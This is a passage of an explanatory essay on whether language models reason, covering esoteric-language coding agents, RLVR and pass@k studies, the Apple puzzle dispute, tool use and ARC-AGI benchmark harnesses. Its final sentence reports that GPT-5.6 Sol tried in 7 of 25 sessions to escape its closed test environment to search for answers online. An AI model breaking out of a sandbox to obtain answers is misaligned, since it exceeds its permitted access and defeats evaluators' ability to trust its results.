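Across the four languages in both studies, GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems, or 99.7%, up from 16. Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weaker agents ranged from 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 down to 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. The same six agents scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that uses real bugs in Python projects.

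The two strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. They instead wrote Python programs that generated the code, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming, though nothing in the instructions suggested it. Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand to add two integers, but it failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked the contents of each memory cell, and used it to generate a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests. It reused the library in later problems. In a separate session with looser rules, it planned a least common multiple program using a method it had already used for the greatest common divisor.

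When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. Generators in languages other than Python also worked. With JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 63. With Rust, they solved 79 and 55. However, to enforce the ban, the researchers took away the agents' command line, which may have hindered them in other ways.

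It is less clear how the agents solved Whitespace. According to Sharma and colleagues' project page, the agents solved it without a generator. But the paper's appendix describes Opus 4.6 writing an 84-line translator before it attempted the first problem.

### Rare or just difficult?

Esoteric languages are rare, and they are also designed to be hard. Brainfuck, for example, provides a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer to the current one. The program [->+<] adds the current cell to the next one by repeating "subtract 1, move right, add 1, and move back left" until the current cell is zero. If the cells contain 3 and 5, they end up containing 0 and 8.

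Adding two integers that a user has typed is much harder. The number 12 arrives as two characters, "1" and "2", which have the codes 49 and 50. The program has to assemble each number from its digits, handle minus signs and results above 255, and turn the sum back into characters. Python does all this in one line. Longer programs also give a model more chances to make a mistake. By LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, a model that got each character right with probability 99.99% would write 24,500 characters without a mistake only about 9% of the time.

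Scores do not fall as the languages become rarer, as they should if rarity were the main cause of failure. Brainfuck has by far the most repositories, yet five of the six agents had their lowest or joint-lowest score in it. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, but it produced the best scores in the first study, while Whitespace produced none. Sharma and Chopra nevertheless group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as the less scarce languages. Repository counts are a rough measure of rarity. Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck, but about 100,000 times as many files by Sharma and colleagues' count.

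The interpreter may also have contributed to the 0% for Whitespace. In the first study, it rejected any program containing a visible character, and models tended to put English text or formatting marks around their code. In the second study, the agents were told that Whitespace ignores visible characters, which matches the language's original definition. Some programs would still have failed with an interpreter that ignored visible characters, because the spaces in an English sentence would have counted as code.

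Even when generators were banned and it had to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, compared with at most five in the first study. The easiest tier has only 20 problems, so at least nine of the 29 came from the harder tiers, in which no model had previously solved any. Both studies used the same model, so its training data cannot explain the improvement. The conditions of the first test must have caused part of the original gap.

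Sharma and Chopra argue that scarcity matters more than difficulty. They point out that AI systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so difficulty alone need not reduce accuracy to a few per cent. But Google DeepMind built those systems specifically for mathematics, and an Olympiad proof does not require keeping track of thousands of unlabelled symbols. A better test, which they also suggest, would use an invented language. Researchers could match its complexity to that of an existing language and vary how much of it a model saw in training.

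Neither study tested people. A programmer with a page of documentation and no way to run code would probably fail most of the Brainfuck problems too. People also make more mistakes in base-nine addition than in ordinary addition, but with enough time, someone who understands carrying can check each column and correct the errors. A fair comparison would give people and models the same chances to test and revise their work. The strongest agents did much better when they had those chances, but Haiku 4.5 solved very few problems in Brainfuck or Befunge-98 however many test runs it had.

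### Is translation a form of reasoning?

A critic could say that the agents did not reason beyond their training data, because they turned problems in a rare language into problems in Python, of which they had seen an enormous amount. Programmers have also published compilers that translate other languages into Brainfuck, so the strategy was not new. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the tasks were outside the training distribution, since they could not inspect the strongest models' training data.

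But the translation still had to be correct. A Python generator produces only the code it is written to produce, so the agent had to work out how to copy a cell, compare two numbers or choose between two actions with eight simple commands. It then had to find and fix its mistakes. Similarly, someone who has to multiply XXIII by LXIV will usually convert them to 23 and 64, get 1,472, and convert that back to MCDLXXII. This is sound reasoning, even though it depends on a familiar number system.

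Sharma and colleagues found that giving weaker agents a written description of Opus 4.6's strategy helped them little. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description. When the researchers added a small library of helper code, which contained no solved problems, Sonnet solved 64, as many as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the code. Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. The main obstacle for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini was therefore writing working helper code, whereas Haiku could not make good use of the code it was given.

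An agent that relies on translation should do well when a new problem has a familiar counterpart and it can check the translation as it goes. An interpreter makes checking easy because it immediately shows what a program does. The agent may do much worse when feedback is slow or the problem resembles nothing it knows. Roitblat's standard for insight is also more demanding than these tests, because it requires a new representation that no existing text supplies. All 80 problems had known solutions in Python, so the tests don't show how an agent would do on a problem without such a solution.

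## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning that the training text did not supply?

The agents that solved the Brainfuck problems run on models trained to do more than match text, so the critics' first premise does not apply to them. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether RLVR adds reasoning or only brings out what the base model had already learned from text.

### How a reward changes the model

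A typical round of RLVR has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.
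4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model learns only from answers it produced itself, which is why some researchers doubt that it can learn anything new this way.

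Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let b(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, q(y) the probability that the trained model gives to it, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β × Σ q(y) log [q(y) / b(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

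q\*(y) = b(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q\*. The first part does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is q\* itself.

Suppose a problem has one right answer, the base model gives it a probability of 0.001, and β is 0.1. The factor for a reward of 1 is exp(10), or about 22,000. The odds of the right answer rise from 1 in 999 to about 22 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

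### Why reweighting can still produce something new

The formula only multiplies probabilities that the base model already assigns, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Taken literally, this limit excludes nothing, because softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability. If reinforcement learning adds nothing because the base model could already produce every answer, then pretraining adds nothing either, because an untrained network could in principle produce any text.

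In practice, training can reward a right answer only if the model produces one. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts will include a success about 0.8% of the time, which is enough if training returns to similar problems often. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, it will never produce a success during training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that limited sampling can shrink the range of answers a model gives in practice.

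However, the formula treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 70% of the time. It will complete a 50-step problem about once in 56 million attempts, so training on such problems alone would be hopeless. But it will complete a five-step problem 17% of the time. If training on five-step problems raises its accuracy to 98% per step, and that accuracy holds on longer problems, it will solve the 50-step problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential drop in success a "Multiplicative Barrier", and argues that RLVR overcomes it by improving steps the model can already do.

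Repeated rounds can have a similar effect. Some developers periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the latest trained model. With β at 0.1, each replacement lets an answer's odds rise by another factor of 22,000. An answer that started at one in a billion could then reach 33% after two rounds and over 99.9% after three, provided that the model finds it during training or learns its steps from easier problems.

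### One attempt or many

To test whether RLVR adds anything, researchers need a practical definition of what the base model could already do. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RLVR it solves A 90% of the time and B never. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

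| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

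The base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RLVR-trained version could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it fundamentally new ones. They left open whether much more training would change this.

They also tested distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger one, and found that it extended the range of problems the smaller model could solve. This counts against the critics' argument, because distillation trains a model to match data, and here it added more than reinforcement learning did.

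The main finding is also a problem for critics. The base models had learned only to predict text, yet they sometimes wrote long, correct solutions to competition problems. If RLVR added no reasoning, then any reasoning in those solutions came from pretraining. A critic could argue instead that the base models were guessing or repeating solutions from their training data.

Ordinary models may keep up with reasoning models best on problems they have already seen in training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens. The two were about equal on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, and further ahead on the 2025 edition. Models did worse on the 2025 problems than on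 the 2024 ones, although people did better, which suggests that some of the older problems were in the training data.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing is also a serious problem for pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after RLVR than before at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the chains of thought, though the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

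Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only correct answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains of reasoning are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound chains average 0.64 above this and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training makes sound chains more common. This requires only that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. A flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer still gets the full reward.

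Guessing cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the chains of thought for 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain for 24 of them. The base models also caught up with the reinforcement-trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

### Longer training and harder problems

The 2026 studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. On easy problems, RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training was better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

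Results on harder problems are mixed. *What Broke & Why* reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the developers canceled a longer training run. The one-problem difference is negligible, and the developers did not test ProRL, a method that trains longer on more varied tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that ProRL extended what models could solve on some difficult programming and out-of-distribution tasks but plateaued on others.

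*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence of new reasoning than it seems, because the base model could have failed by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second set of 256 attempts would sometimes succeed without any training.

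A second experiment in the same study is more convincing. The researchers sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. A drop in pass@256 may therefore reflect too much practice on problems the model can already solve, which could hide gains on other problems.

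*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation. RLVR leaves most of the network's internal representations unchanged, so the model improves mainly on problems that suit those representations. It can learn to solve hard problems, but it forgets how to solve some easy ones as it does so. Where it forgets little, as on some out-of-distribution tasks, pass@k can rise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examined a training method designed to preserve the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. It found that the method did better mainly because the model remained able to solve more of those problems.

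Studies of the networks' internals also disagree about how much RLVR changes them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR alters a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Both could be right if training develops a few features and leaves most of the network unchanged. The 13 features may also have existed in the base model without being linked to reasoning.

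### Combining skills

A model could also gain new abilities by combining skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems on each skill, but they usually failed when a problem required two skills together. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy.

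*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports better results on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 8, 3, 5 and 2, for example, (8 − 3) × (5 − 2) makes 15 and 8 + (3 × (5 − 2)) makes 17. The trained models handled puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and used new arrangements of brackets. They learned balanced expressions like the first before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in the second, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to choose the 8 before it has worked out the rest.

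Reinforcement learning seems to help much more when a model has already had some practice at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems. The models improved substantially if the worked examples had included chains of two, but did not improve at all if the examples had covered only single sub-problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

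*Composition-RL* (2026) also used two-part problems for training. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training only on those skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Similarly, the small networks trained on letter strings could fail to combine familiar operations if their training data never required it.

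RLVR can therefore produce solutions that the base model would almost never have found, but it mostly doesn't when training is short and the problems are familiar. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this research used models of at most 32 billion parameters because RLVR is expensive. The results may not hold for the largest models.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The better-known part of *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested how far reasoning models can follow a rule. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents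 cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

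In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had counted failures on such puzzles against the models. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would also exceed the models' output limits, and models sometimes stopped early and output a message that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen prompted several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

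The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to five pairs in their revised paper. They pointed out that models had begun to fail with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The objection about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi needs about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, and the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came before the limit and suggested that models were stopping on their own. The program for 15 disks is weak evidence of original reasoning, because the solution is in many textbooks.

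A different explanation is that models have learned the rule but occasionally make a mistake applying it. If a model gets each move wrong 0.5% of the time and never corrects itself, it will solve 53% of puzzles with 7 disks, 28% with 8 and 0.6% with 10. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this with 10 disks and a prompt that gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule was to write the move number in binary, find the rightmost 1 and count its position from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so disk 3 moves. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way expected if small random errors accumulate.

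This explains much of the collapse, but not all of it. In the Apple tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If this happened consistently, a constant error rate would be unlikely to explain it. The same model made only about four correct moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the difference may be another effect of familiarity.

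In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which avoided long outputs, but the model still had serious trouble with about 8 or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often got stuck in loops.

In River Crossing, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. No such routine works with the smaller boat, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle takes.

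### Do tools and search count as part of the reasoner?

These models are all from 2025, but newer ones also fail at long calculations without tools. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is true or false for a given row of bits, and the row's label shows whether the number of true terms is odd or even. The model received the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows. It had to cancel the effect of the known terms and work out which three of 12 bits made up the next term, a choice among 220 possibilities. The formulas were random, so the models are unlikely to have seen them before.

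| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

With 127 known terms, a model has to evaluate about 2,000 terms across the 32 rows. If it got each one right 99.8% of the time, it would get all of them right less than 2% of the time. An interpreter does not make these errors. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in the prompt but no longer let them run code. Both models got the next step right less than 1% of the time, so they needed the interpreter to carry out the calculation even when they had a working method.

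Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare allowing tools to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. They also argue that programs for their puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could pass by recalling one. But they accept that testing with tools is informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to develop one.

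Their position is reasonable for a test of what a network can do alone, but less reasonable as a general definition of reasoning, because few people could evaluate 2,000 terms without a mistake, and those who tried would want at least pencil and paper. Like pencil and paper, a chain of thought is external memory, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed it.

How much credit a model deserves for a solution depends on how much of it the tool supplies. A Python interpreter runs any program and contains no information about the problem, so the method has to come from the model, as it did when agents wrote their own generators for Brainfuck. A ready-made puzzle solver supplies the method, and a web search may supply the answer. In those cases the model deserves credit only for recognising what to use.

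Critics also have to distinguish the network alone from a model with an interpreter. The third premise of their argument is that the model's design includes no separate mechanism for reasoning. An interpreter is a separate mechanism for carrying out exact steps, so the premise is hard to defend for a model that has one. Critics can restrict the argument to the network alone, but then the conclusion does not cover the coding agents that people use.

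Search, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and a checker picks out a correct one, raises a similar question. A base model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. With a reliable checker and no further training, the same model has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 1,000 attempts. The model still produces the solution, but the checker determines that it is correct. Programs can do this for code with good tests or for a formal proof, but not for most essays or business plans.

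## How do models perform on puzzles designed to be new to them?

A model may score high on a test because it reasons well, or because its developers trained it on many similar problems. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make the second explanation less likely. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so learning one rule should help little with the next. People can work out the rules without training.

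### Skill and the experience behind it

In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what is built in before it starts to learn) and its experience (what it then learns from).

Suppose two players each win 60% of their games against the same opponent, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. If the rules change, the first player may recover by the next day, while the second may need millions more games. A programmer could also write a winning strategy into a program that never practises, but that program would be useless under the new rules. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because developers can produce one with enough data or built-in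 knowledge.

A better test uses tasks that nobody could have practised and that require only knowledge everyone shares. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the prior knowledge that ARC tasks require, including the idea of an object, basic topology and elementary arithmetic. Children usually acquire these concepts before the age of four.

### Coloured grids

The first version of the grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, typically shows three example pairs and allows two attempts at transforming a new grid by the same rule. An invented task in this format might look like this:

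- **Pair 1:** The first grid has a grey line along the bottom and three red squares scattered above it. In the second grid, the squares have dropped onto the line.
- **Pair 2:** The line runs down the left side, and the red squares have slid left until they touch it.
- **Test:** The line runs along the top, and the squares are blue.

The squares should move up to the line and stay blue. No square in the two pairs was blue or moved up, so a solver that copied the movement from either pair would fail. It needs the more abstract rule that squares move to the line. A language model also has to find this rule in rows of text, where each digit stands for a colour.

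ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format but used more complex tasks. Members of the public tried the tasks first, and each task was solved by at least two of them. The organisers keep two sets of 120 tasks secret. One is fully private. They use the other, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, where they could leak.

In May 2025, the best language models scored about 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Later that year, Chollet and colleagues measured 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per task, with software that had the model refine its answers repeatedly. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*).

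Much simpler systems can also solve some of these puzzles. CompressARC is a 76,000-parameter network that starts untrained and learns from a single puzzle by looking for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. Its program searches for short rules that fit the grids, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Neither system could hold a conversation or write an essay, so a moderate score on the grids doesn't require broad intelligence. But the results support the idea that preferring short descriptions can lead a system to the right rule from very few examples.

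### Does reasoning depend on knowledge?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models are reliable only where their pretraining data cover the subject well and their answers can be checked. They cited ARC-AGI-2 and the models' results in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a major programming contest. They wrote that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way.

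The examples fit this claim but barely test it. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can measure how well the pretraining data cover a subject. If researchers infer good coverage mainly from good performance, no result could contradict the claim. People also reason less reliably about unfamiliar material, such as sums in base nine.

A test of Gemini 3 Deep Think gave more specific evidence of contamination. The prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but in its chain of thought the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. The model could not have worked out these colours from the digits alone, so ARC puzzles were probably well represented in its training data.

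Chollet and colleagues also describe a new form of contamination, in which a model can prepare for secret test items by training on public ones that closely resemble them. They thought this was happening with both sets of grids, but could not tell whether the developers had intended it or how much it had raised the scores. The colour names show that the model had learned the format, but it still had to work out the rule of each secret puzzle.

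Roitblat imagined a developer who generates possible puzzles and trains a model on them. The team that won the 2025 ARC competition did something similar on a small scale, using large amounts of computer-generated training data. It also trained its model further on each new puzzle's examples. With these methods, the model scored 24% on the private tasks, far below what the large commercial models reached a few months later.

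### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a coloured grid and can act in a few ways, such as pressing a numbered button or clicking on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning before planning how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels may add new mechanics.

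The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions that change the game count. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the designers squared the ratio to penalise trial and error, and gave later levels more weight. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was using the median player among those who completed the level, which is an easier standard to meet. (ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.)

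At least two testers solved each game, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

At launch, the best model scored 0.37%, and when ARC Prize revised the results in April, the best score became 0.50%. The table gives scores on the semi-private games:

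| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own (Standard) | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

These percentages depend on how many actions a model takes as well as which levels it completes. A model that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 7.8%. The earliest scores, however, do show that the models failed almost completely. The designers planned to stop a model at five times the human number of actions, so any level it completed would score at least 4%. Under that rule, a model with a total score of 0.50% completed levels that carried at most an eighth of the total weight.

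### New games mistaken for old ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at why two later models still scored below 1%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but did not turn this into a rule about the game. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. Within six steps, Opus 4.7 had seen one button rotate the container and another dip it in paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

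Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. The game ls20 is about finding combinations of keys, but GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, an arcade game about bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks. It also scored 0%. In other runs, models tried to interpret what they saw as Tetris, Pong or Frogger and wasted actions on things that matter only in those games.

Models sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets, trying to fill them, and never recovered.

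These failures are what critics would expect from a system that extends familiar patterns instead of working out new rules. People also compare new games with old ones, but they usually drop the comparison when it stops working. But the study relies on the models' own accounts of their reasoning, which can be wrong, as Claude's explanation of how it added numbers was. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so its accounts came from separate runs in which the researchers prompted it to explain itself.

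### How much should a model remember?

OpenAI blamed part of the problem on the harness, ARC Prize's testing software. After every action, the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private chain of thought. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its chain of thought and received a summary when the record grew too long (a method called compaction). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model's parameters had not changed, so the lower score had underestimated how well it could learn a new game. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products. The official test therefore ran the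 model under conditions unlike its training.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. The public set seems to be easier, at least for Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness.

ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its harness simple, since software written for a particular game can contain much of the solution. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder reports that Chollet told OpenAI that software built for the benchmark remains off limits, but general settings available to any customer are fair if the settings and the cost are reported with the results.

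ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of result, labelled separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning and summarise long records. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should need only the Standard harness, and it uses Standard scores to compare models from different companies.

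Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score much more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

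The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of whether a model can work out new rules, because it lets the model remember what it was thinking a moment earlier, as human testers could. The Standard harness also tests whether the model can take good notes before it loses everything else, and the 37-point gap shows that Astra had trouble with this.

Access to a computer can make a similar difference. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a test by the developer Jeremy Berman. He gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of what had happened, but no code or detailed prompt written for ARC. It solved 24 of the 25 public games on a single run and scored 96.2%. It wrote 269 programs, including a working simulator for each of nine games. With the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7%, and in 7 of its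 25 sessions it tried to escape the closed test environment to look for answers online.

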